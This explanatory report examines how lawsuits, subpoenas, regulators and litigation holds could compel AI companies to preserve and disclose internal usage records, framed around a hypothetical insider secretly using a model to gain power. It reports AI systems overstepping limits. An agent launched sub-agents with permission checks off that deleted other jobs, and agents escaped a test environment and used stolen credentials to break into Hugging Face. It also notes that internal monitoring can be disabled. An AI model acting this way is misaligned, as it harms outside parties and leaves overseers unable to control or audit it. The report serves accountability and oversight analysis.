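# Court-ordered preservation and discovery of AI companies' internal records

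## What records an AI company keeps and what a court can do with them

In the United States, a court hearing a lawsuit can order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete, give them to its opponent and, sometimes, make them public. Most of this happens during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can require the other side and outsiders to hand over documents and testify. Discovery is unusually broad in the United States, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters. The New York Times and other copyright owners have used it against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and so has Elon Musk in Musk v. OpenAI.

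An AI developer also keeps, or could keep, records of how its staff use models that nobody outside the company has. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier models, the most capable of their time, are used internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models are never released. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release and which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a model it offered to outsiders by invitation.

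Suppose a senior person at an AI company secretly uses an AI model to gain power, for instance by breaking into a rival's systems or planning how to remove a hostile board. The company's monitoring software, security team and directors miss it, or the insider controls them. A year later, somebody sues. Whether a court could find out what happened depends first on whether a record exists.

### The records and who controls them

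Six kinds of record would be relevant to the question. The first two rows of the table together cover what lawyers might call internal usage records, which show what a company's own staff did with its models. Companies divide the work differently, so the third column gives only the usual arrangement.

| Record | What a court could learn from it | Who usually controls it | Who else may hold a copy or a trace |
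|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and agent runs by staff | What the insider asked for and what the model did | Teams running internal AI systems and monitoring | Cloud providers (computing use, network traffic) |
| Access grants and approvals | Who could use the model or copy it, and who agreed | Security team | Vendors of login and identity software |
| Training and evaluation records | What the model was capable of, and whether someone altered it | Research and safety teams | Outside evaluators |
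| Code history | Who changed a safeguard or a logging rule, and when | Engineering teams | Code-hosting services |
| Staff messages | What people knew and intended | IT and legal departments; staff, for their own phones | Recipients, messaging services |
| Board papers | What directors heard and approved | General counsel or company secretary | Directors, outside law firms |

The company formally controls nearly all of these records. The last column matters because, in practice, whoever can change a retention setting or an access list controls them, and an insider senior enough to be dangerous may be that person's boss.

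Records of prompts, outputs and agent runs (tasks that a model carries out by itself, using software tools) are the most direct evidence, but also the least complete. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), a survey of AI companies, asked whether firms logged all inputs and outputs from internal use and kept them for at least 30 days. Only one respondent ticked that option. If misuse comes to light a year later, logs kept for only 30 days will be gone.

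An incident at Anthropic shows how missing logs can limit a later investigation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts how an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some leftover instructions, the agent launched further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of those deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how people noticed the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no record to check. Nobody in this incident was hiding anything, but a court investigating someone who was would face the same lack of records.

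Logging means storing a record of what happened, and monitoring means having a person or a program read it. Anthropic's automated monitors read only 0.2% of some internal traffic, a poor rate for catching misuse as it happens. But a court examines records after the fact, so it can use an unread transcript as long as the company still has it. The contractor chats in The Next Web's headline are an example. For eleven months, a setting switched off both the filters against biological weapons and the logging of whatever the filters would have flagged. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could later run a model over every human turn. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

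In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, though a determined insider poses a somewhat different problem. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's admission that its monitoring still misses some employees and some use on its most sensitive clusters. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but described them only in an unredacted version of its report, which a litigant might want. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats logging and analysing all internal use of frontier models as the minimum to ask for,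 a standard that, on the evidence so far, not every developer meets.

Companies' written policies suggest that access and approval records are better, at least for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the company's protections for unreleased weights. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights, although sophisticated insiders are outside the scope of its current security standard. But an insider who only wants to use the model doesn't need to copy the weights. For that kind of access, OpenAI promises limits and regular review but says only that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access.

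Training and evaluation records are hard to use because there are so many of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet. There are also summaries, such as the reports in which OpenAI documents its risk assessments and its justification for accepting the remaining risk. These are far easier to read, but an insider who controls the process also helps write them. Some of the raw evidence is held outside the company. When the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had acted against real targets during its tests, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

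Code history can help to show whether something was an oversight or a decision. If a setting turned off logging for eleven months, the history may show who introduced it and what explanation they gave. Staff messages can help to show motive. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it to review a draft of the August report. According to The Next Web, the review disclosed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the company's risk rating. Readers would not have guessed this from the rating alone. Board papers would matter most for establishing what the directors knew. At OpenAI, for example, material changes to the governance framework go before the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a project was kept secret from the board, its absence from the papers might be the useful finding.

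### Customers' output logs are a different record

The best-known preservation order against an AI company concerned output logs, not any of these six. Output logs are the stored record of what users typed to a model and what it answered. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan describe in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The copyright owners suing OpenAI wanted the logs as evidence of what ChatGPT produced for the public.

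Even a complete set of those conversations would not show an executive's use of an unreleased model, since that use would not have passed through the public product. The two records can overlap if an insider uses an ordinary customer account, but an insider with access to a better model has little reason to. The order is good evidence that a court can make an AI company keep a vast body of data, but it does not establish whether a court would order a company to keep records of its staff's own use.

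*Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) contrasts two requests in the same litigation. The court ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT logs, but it refused to make The New York Times produce logs of its own use of generative AI. The Times would have had to review more than 80,000 entries, which the court estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. The court found the logs irrelevant to the central issue, and said the burden would be out of proportion to the needs of the case even if they were relevant. In a suit over an insider's misuse of a model, staff use would be the central issue, so the refusal does not settle much about such a case. It does suggest that how a plaintiff frames the claim determines which logs are discoverable.

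### A federal civil case from complaint to appeal

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction and asks for relief. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, lists three main forms of relief: a declaration of the parties' rights, an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) and money. Federal courts hear only certain disputes, mainly those that involve federal law or the Constitution, those between residents of different states with more than $75,000 at stake, and those in which the US government is a party. Other disputes go to state courts, which have their own rules.

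The defendant generally has 21 days to answer the complaint or move to dismiss it. The motion may argue that the plaintiff lacks standing, meaning a connection to the matter and a harm from it, or that the complaint fails to state a claim the law recognises. This stage is awkward for a plaintiff who suspects secret misconduct, because they have to describe the wrong before seeing the records that would prove it.

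If the case continues, the parties normally move to discovery on a schedule the judge sets. They exchange documents and take depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath while a court reporter transcribes the testimony. After discovery, and sometimes before, either side can ask for summary judgment. The judge grants it if no factual dispute requires a trial and the law clearly favours one side. The vast majority of cases end before trial, either by such a ruling or by settlement.

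At trial, the plaintiff must prove the case to a jury, or to a judge if there is no jury, by a preponderance of the evidence, which U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains as more likely than not. This standard is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. The loser ordinarily has 30 days from the judgment to file a notice of appeal. A court of appeals then reviews whether the trial judge applied the law correctly and does not look for new facts. The Congressional Research Service (2019) put the median time from filing to trial at 27 months.

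Two judges often share a federal case. The district judge presides and decides the claims. A magistrate judge prepares the case for trial, which in practice means handling many of the disputes over documents, and can also try a civil case if both parties agree, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Welcome to the Federal Courts*. A party that loses before the magistrate judge can object to the district judge, as OpenAI did over the ChatGPT logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the logs and declined to reconsider in December 2025. The district court overruled OpenAI's objection and affirmed her order in January 2026.

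### Preserving, producing and publishing

Records in a lawsuit can be preserved, produced or published, and news reports about court orders tend to blur the differences. A company that *preserves* a record keeps it, but the other side may never see it. A company that *produces* a record gives it to the other side, often under a protective order that limits who may read it and what they may do with it. A record is *published* when anyone may read it, usually because a party files it with the court or shows it at trial.

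Most of the material drops out at each step. A company may preserve millions of logs and produce only a sample, and a handful of pages may reach the public file. The public can read the complaint and virtually all related filings in a federal civil case through an online system called PACER, unless the court seals them (keeps them out of public view). But evidence that the parties only exchange in discovery is not part of the trial record, and journalists have no right to attend depositions. If the parties settle, the evidence and the terms may stay private permanently. An opponent's lawyers can therefore know exactly what an insider did while the public, and perhaps the company's own staff, do not.

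### Seven tests for a reviewer of last resort

A reviewer of last resort is a body that can examine conduct after boards, auditors and regulators have failed to do so. Civil courts exist to settle disputes between parties, not to fill this role, and they uncover facts about a company only in the course of settling a dispute. Whether they could fill the role anyway depends on the answers to seven questions.

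1. Can someone trigger the review? A court does not open an inquiry by itself. Somebody with standing has to sue, and has to know or suspect enough to write a complaint.
2. Does the review reach the right records? For secret misuse these are above all the internal usage records, and a request for customers' logs or official risk reports would miss them.
3. Do the records survive until a court can protect them? This covers routine deletion and deliberate destruction, and also the record that the company never made.
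4. Can the reader understand them? The first outsiders to read an agent's transcripts will be opposing lawyers and their experts, possibly with many millions of pages in front of them and a deadline.
5. Does it come in time? A finding that arrives after the insider has consolidated control is worth much less than one that arrives before.
6. Does the public learn of it? Legislators, shareholders and staff can act only on what gets past protective orders, sealing and settlement.
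7. Can the court impose a remedy? It can award money or issue an injunction, but an order has to bind the person who actually holds the power, and that person has to obey it.

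## Who can demand the records and with which legal instrument

No outsider has a general right to read an AI company's internal records. A person or agency that wants them needs a legal instrument that compels someone to hand them over, and US law has eight main ones. These differ mainly in how much whoever uses them must already know. A private plaintiff usually has to know a good deal, while prosecutors and regulators can choose to start from a suspicion.

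| Instrument | Who may use it | What they must show first | What it reaches | How the target can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil suit | Anyone with standing | Plausible facts that add up to a legal claim | Relevant, proportionate records that the opponent controls; its witnesses | Motion to dismiss; arbitration clause; objections to requests |
| Rule 45 subpoena | A party to a pending suit | Relevance to that suit | Outsiders' documents and testimony | Written objection, usually within 14 days; motion to quash |
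| Rule 27 petition | Someone who expects to sue but cannot yet | What the witness would say, and why it cannot wait | Testimony, sometimes documents | Argument that the petitioner is looking for a claim |
| Delaware section 220 | A shareholder | Good faith and a proper purpose | Mainly formal board papers | Refusal, so that the shareholder has to sue |
| Civil investigative demand | The FTC; state attorneys general | A lawful inquiry and reasonable relevance | Documents, written answers, testimony | Petition to quash; refusal until a court enforces it |
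| Grand jury subpoena | Prosecutors | Very little | Documents and testimony | Motion to quash, which rarely succeeds |
| Search warrant | Police and prosecutors | Probable cause, to a judge's satisfaction | The places, devices and accounts that the warrant names | Only a challenge afterwards |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee, which the majority controls | A legislative purpose | Documents and testimony, often in public | Negotiation, delay, a court fight |

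### Instruments for private parties

A civil suit gives a private party the most access to a company's internal records, but reaching the discovery stage is hard. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side can obtain any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. A plaintiff can therefore request prompts, access grants, code history and staff messages together, then question the people responsible for them under oath.

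Once a suit exists, a lawyer for either side can sign a Rule 45 subpoena to a third party without first asking a judge. This could be valuable against an insider who controls the AI company's own systems, because the insider does not control a cloud provider's records of computing use and network traffic. If the provider objects, the lawyer has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the judge must protect the provider from undue burden. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also generally bars companies that offer storage or messaging to the public from giving the contents of a customer's communications to a civil litigant. A cloud provider could therefore probably show that an account ran thousands of processors one weekend, but not what anyone typed. The litigant has to seek that content from the AI company, which a judge can order to retrieve its own data.

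Rule 27 allows a person who cannot yet sue to ask a federal court for testimony before a case begins. The petitioner must name the witnesses, describe the testimony expected from each, and explain why the case cannot be brought now. Federal judges treat the rule as a way to preserve known evidence, such as the account of a dying witness, so it would help a plaintiff whose informant is about to leave the country. They refuse petitions from people who only suspect misuse and want to find out whether they have a claim. Some states allow more. Texas's Rule 202, for example, permits depositions to investigate a potential claim if a judge finds that the likely benefit outweighs the burden.

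Shareholders can separately demand records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which covers both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company. The law firm Cooley (2025) explains that Delaware courts used to let shareholders obtain emails and texts, sometimes going back many years, if they could show a "credible basis" to suspect wrongdoing. That standard is much lower than the one a lawsuit must meet, and shareholders often used what they found to write a complaint.

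In March 2025 the Delaware legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes the new definition of "books and records" as a list of formal corporate documents, such as minutes and board materials. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes two situations in which the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can go beyond the list. If the company lacks some of the listed documents, the court can order their "functional equivalent", so directors who run a company by text message may still have to produce the texts. Otherwise, the shareholder must have a "compelling need" for the extra records and, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that they are necessary and essential to the shareholder's purpose.

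The change removes most of this route's value for uncovering secret misuse. An insider who hid a project from the board would have left nothing about it in the board's papers, and a shareholder who already had clear and convincing evidence would have less need to inspect anything. The courts may still soften the new rules. The Delaware Supreme Court has upheld other parts of the same legislation but did not address the inspection changes, according to Klehr Harrison.

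### Instruments for governments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can demand documents before it has a complaint that would survive in court. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), federal courts have enforced such demands if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the request is not too indefinite and the material is reasonably relevant. The agency can investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law.

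The FTC has already used this power on AI developers. In October 2026 a spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies. A request about security incidents could well cover internal usage records. But the FTC was investigating harm to consumers, and an executive who used a model to outmanoeuvre the board would not obviously have harmed them. To investigate such a case, the agency would need a legal basis, perhaps that the company had broken a public promise about safeguards.

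State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws, and because there are fifty of them, a company can't easily escape scrutiny by winning over one government. *OpenAI's Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a group of them served a subpoena on OpenAI in June 2026. Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a data breach that August. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general began with a probe, widened it to possible criminal charges, and sued OpenAI on 1 June. An attorney general can thus collect documents before deciding what to allege, which private plaintiffs cannot do.

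Criminal investigators have the strongest instruments. A grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring federal charges, can subpoena documents without probable cause. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a company that objects on grounds of relevance must show that there is no reasonable possibility that the request will produce relevant information. A search warrant requires investigators to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place or account, but it lets officers take the records themselves instead of relying on the company to choose what to hand over. Investigators can also serve the warrant on a cloud provider and obtain a court order that forbids the provider to tell its customer. If the provider holds the data in readable form, they could copy an insider's prompts without the insider's knowledge.

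These instruments require a suspected crime. Breaking into a rival's computers is a crime, but planning how to remove a hostile board may not be. Because grand jury proceedings are secret, the public may also learn nothing unless prosecutors bring charges.

Congress can investigate conduct that is lawful but alarming, as long as the inquiry serves a legislative purpose, and it can publish what it finds. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted AI executives to testify about a run of security incidents. As the minority party, they could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena, so 29 of them signed a letter to OpenAI instead (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that, following the midterm elections, Democrats take control of both chambers, and of the power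 to subpoena, on 3 January 2027. A witness who defies a committee risks prosecution for contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a civil suit to enforce the subpoena can outlast the Congress that issued it.

Officials who can act on suspicion can also decline to act, or choose their targets for reasons other than suspicion. Curi notes that Anthropic had warned investors of disproportionate government scrutiny. Whether or not that warning was fair, an insider with friends in the administration would presumably receive less scrutiny than one without. This is the main reason it matters whether private parties can obtain the records on their own.

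### Standing

To have standing in federal court under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a ruling must be able to remedy it. A company whose servers an insider broke into would easily have standing. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, probably would too. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, as Chan recounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A citizen who worries that somebody at an AI company is gathering too much power would not have standing, even with good reasons for the worry.

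Secrecy makes the test harder to meet, even for real victims. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed secret government surveillance. They thought it likely that officials were intercepting their calls, but could not prove it because the list of targets was secret. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that their fears were too speculative. A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked an order that made the telephone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, therefore had a document to rely on, which the earlier plaintiffs had lacked, and in 2015 a federal appeals court let it challenge the call-records programme.

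Shareholders can sometimes bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf for harm its managers did to it. They generally must have owned shares when the harm occurred, and must either first ask the board to sue or explain in detail why asking would be futile. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which must weigh a stated public benefit against profit. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce that duty only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a private company, few shareholders other than major investors would qualify.

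### The plausibility rule

A plaintiff with standing still has to write a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. In that case, customers accused telephone companies of secretly agreeing not to compete, but could show only that the companies had behaved alike, which each might have done for its own reasons. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Court applied this test to all federal civil cases and instructed judges to disregard bare conclusions ("the defendants conspired"), assume that the remaining facts are true, and ask whether they plausibly point to wrongdoing. If an innocent explanation fits those facts just as well, the complaint usually fails, and the plaintiff is not entitled to discovery to repair it.

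The Court worried that discovery can be so expensive that a defendant will pay to settle a baseless claim. AI companies also have rivals who would want to read their internal records. These concerns are reasonable, but when misuse is secret the rule becomes circular, because only discovery would supply the facts that the complaint needs. Evidence visible from outside the company will nearly always have an innocent explanation. Ordinary criminals might have carried out the break-in, and the hostile director might have lost an ordinary boardroom fight.

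Plaintiffs who lack the records they need to support a claim still have some options. Several federal appeals courts, including those covering New York and California, let plaintiffs allege facts "on information and belief" when only the defendant could know them, though other facts must still make the inference plausible. The victim of a break-in can also sue unnamed defendants and ask the judge for early subpoenas to identify them. A rival could use its own server logs to trace the attack to a hosting company, then to a customer account, and perhaps to an AI developer. Both methods require evidence from outside the developer, and a capable model might help an insider leave very little of it.

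### xAI v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI ran into the plausibility rule twice. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets, after eight xAI staff had left for OpenAI around the same time. xAI knew enough about its own side of the events to allege that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code to his own device. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, recounts that both engineers had exchanged messages with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted app.

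xAI could not describe anything that happened inside OpenAI. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed its complaint, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets, put them into its systems or made the job offers depend on them. California law also rejects the argument that a new employee will inevitably use what they know, so xAI could not rely on the hiring alone.

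An early court order that xAI won ended up weakening its case against OpenAI. The order kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of its material, and OpenAI withdrew his offer. Because Li never started, Beck Reed Riden points out, there was no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took.

Lin let xAI try again, and the new version of its suit claimed that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets about Grok, xAI's chatbot. She dismissed that too on 15 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she ruled that asking a recruit to talk about past work is not encouraging theft. She also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. This dismissal was final because Lin thought it would be "futile" to continue, according to Claims Journal's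 *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI may have done nothing wrong, in which case the rule spared it an expensive search of its code by a competitor. The dismissal does not settle whether it did, because the judge assessed xAI's allegations, not OpenAI's records. But xAI was rich and technically expert, could examine its own logs, and was separately suing Li, and most people who suspect secret misuse would not start with all of those advantages.

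A plaintiff has a stronger case when the defendant's behaviour is visible and hard to explain innocently. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of taking its code to a new firm. The new firm demonstrated advanced driving technology ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently so fast. The judge accepted the inference and issued an injunction. Beck Reed Riden suggest looking for similar signs in AI cases, but warn that new capabilities appear so often that a suspicious jump is hard to tell from an ordinary one. An insider's misuse is even harder to detect this way because it may leave no product to inspect.

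### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). There appears to have been no ruling by early December.

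The plaintiffs, a group of campaigners, have avoided some of the federal barriers by suing in state court. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time or other resources to counter the unfair practice, as long as it did so for reasons other than the lawsuit. Federal law is stricter. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that a group cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something. The nuisance claim may be harder, since California requires a private plaintiff to have suffered a special injury that the general public did not.

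The complaint can also be pleaded without the companies' internal records, because it targets things they do openly. Its evidence includes executives' warnings about catastrophe and publicly reported incidents in which AI systems attacked outsiders. California state courts do not apply *Twombly*, and a plaintiff there can normally request documents from ten days after serving the summons, although a judge can pause this.

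If the case gets that far, the plaintiffs could plausibly ask for records of how models escaped control, which would include some internal usage records. They could not plausibly ask for records of one executive's secret project unless they already had a reason to connect it with the practices they are challenging. The suit might therefore give them access to the companies' safety records, but it is unlikely to uncover misconduct that nobody has noticed.

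### Employees and arbitration clauses

A dismissed employee can establish standing far more easily, since losing a job is a concrete injury. Employees also know more than outsiders. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Chan, the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

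The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and their letter states that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The public evidence does not settle which account of the motive is right. As of early December, none of the three appears to have sued.

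A retaliation suit would be one way to find out. The plaintiffs could request the investigation file, the policies in question and the messages of whoever made the decision, and compare how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar material. They might also obtain records of the incident to show what they had been trying to report. It is less clear whether the law protects them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients. Other California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, but a dispute over safety priorities need not involve one.

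Many employees cannot take such a dispute to court because they signed a contract that sends it to arbitration, a private process in which a paid arbitrator replaces the judge. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld clauses that require employees to arbitrate individually. An arbitration clause may keep a company's records private more effectively than any objection the company could raise in court. Arbitrators can order some discovery, but usually much less than a court would, and they have weaker powers over outsiders such as cloud providers. Arbitration also has no public docket for journalists to read.

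Arbitration clauses generally bind only the people who agreed to them, so someone at a rival company who was harmed by an insider could still sue. Congress has also exempted some claims, including whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers fraud at listed companies. Under *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), an employee's arbitration clause does not stop a government agency from bringing its own case. An employee who has to arbitrate can therefore still tell an attorney general which documents exist, and the attorney general has the power to demand them.

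### Records and litigants abroad

Courts elsewhere generally give litigants less access to records. In England's business courts, each side must disclose the documents it relies on and those it knows to be adverse to its case. A wider search requires the judge's approval, and lawyers do not routinely question witnesses before trial. English courts can still order a third party involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, under a doctrine named after the 1974 *Norwich Pharmacal* case. For example, a cloud provider might have to name a customer.

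Most civil-law countries, such as Germany, have nothing like American discovery. A litigant typically has to identify a specific document and persuade the judge to order its production, which is close to impossible for a plaintiff who does not know what exists. France is an exception. A judge there can authorise a search for evidence before any suit is filed, sometimes without warning the target, if the applicant shows a legitimate reason.

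Foreign litigants can also use American discovery. Under 28 U.S.C. 1782, a US district court may order a person or company in its district to provide documents or testimony for use in a foreign proceeding. When the chip maker AMD complained about its competitor Intel to the European Commission, it asked a court in California for Intel's documents. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the court had the power to order them, even though the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. The applicant doesn't have to file an American complaint, so the *Twombly* pleading standard doesn't apply. But the power is discretionary. The California judge ultimately denied AMD's request, and an applicant with little evidence of misuse should expect the same result.

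Regulators abroad also have powers to request records. Bot Mutiny cites a report that the European Union's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, although legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies. Chinese developers' records are probably the hardest to obtain. An American judge can order a company under US jurisdiction to produce documents from anywhere in the world, but China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids handing data stored in China to a foreign court without the Chinese government's permission.

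## Litigation holds and the 2025 ChatGPT preservation order

No one can use a subpoena or lawsuit to obtain records that no longer exist. AI companies delete some of their records after 30 days, and a lawsuit can take months to prepare. The law therefore requires a company to stop deleting relevant material once it reasonably anticipates litigation, even if no judge has ordered it to and no one yet has a right to see the material.

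### When the duty to preserve begins

American lawyers usually trace the modern rule to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. Laura Zubulake, who sold equities at the bank, complained to the federal employment discrimination agency in August 2001 and sued the following year. UBS could not find several backup tapes, and staff had deleted emails about her. In a 2003 ruling, Judge Shira Scheindlin held that the bank's duty to preserve had begun in April 2001, before any formal complaint. Zubulake's manager admitted that he was worried by then that she might sue. Colleagues were also labelling emails about her as privileged legal communications, although no lawyer had sent or received them.

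A company therefore can't wait for a complaint before it stops deleting records. A letter threatening a suit normally triggers the duty to preserve them, as does an event that makes a suit likely, such as the dismissal of a senior employee who alleges misconduct. The mere possibility of a suit is not enough, because every large company would then have to keep everything permanently. By this standard, OpenAI probably had to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in as soon as it knew that its agents had entered another company's servers, whether or not Hugging Face ever sues.

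### How a litigation hold works

A company carries out the duty through a litigation hold, which suspends its routine deletion of records. In-house lawyers send a notice to the people likely to have relevant records, whom Scheindlin called the "key players". The notice describes the dispute, lists the relevant dates and kinds of record, and tells recipients to keep any records that match, including messages on their own phones. In a suit over misuse of an internal model, the key players would include the suspected insider, whoever granted that person access, the security staff who ran the monitoring, and any executives who received monitoring reports.

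A hold notice doesn't stop automatic deletion, so IT staff have to find each rule that would destroy relevant material, such as a setting that clears chat messages after 90 days, and either switch it off or exempt the people covered by the hold. If a recipient has a motive to destroy evidence, a careful company copies that person's accounts before sending the notice. Scheindlin added in 2004 that lawyers must check whether people are complying and remind them periodically. UBS staff had kept deleting emails after the bank's lawyers told them to stop.

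The opposing party can also send a preservation letter. This makes it hard for the recipient to claim ignorance later, though it does not create the duty to preserve. The New York Times and the other news publishers suing OpenAI, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), quote from the letter that The Times sent on 23 January 2024, four weeks after it sued. In it, The Times asked OpenAI to keep documents about users' requests and the models' output, including output that repeated training material. OpenAI answered on 29 February that keeping all ChatGPT inputs and outputs indefinitely would be disproportionate and unfeasible.

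OpenAI was right that the duty to preserve records has limits. Scheindlin herself wrote that a rule requiring companies to keep every email and every backup tape would "cripple" large corporations. Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic records, requires a party to take "reasonable steps" to preserve them, and the official notes to the 2015 version list proportionality as a factor in deciding what is reasonable. In a brief to the New York court, OpenAI (2025) relied on *Griffith v. TikTok* (2024), in which TikTok had kept deleting data after two weeks during a lawsuit. The California judge declined to punish TikTok because keeping the data would have cost millions of dollars and raised privacy concerns, and because TikTok had offered a sample of the data.

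Companies outside the lawsuit generally have no duty to preserve anything until they receive a subpoena. A plaintiff who expects to need a cloud provider's network records should therefore ask for them early.

### When a judge adds an order

Most lawsuits never involve a preservation order because the duty to preserve evidence applies automatically. A party asks for an order when the two sides disagree about what the duty covers, or when it fears that evidence will soon be lost. The order replaces a general standard of reasonableness with a specific instruction, and a judge can punish a company for disobeying it without first deciding whether the company should have expected a lawsuit.

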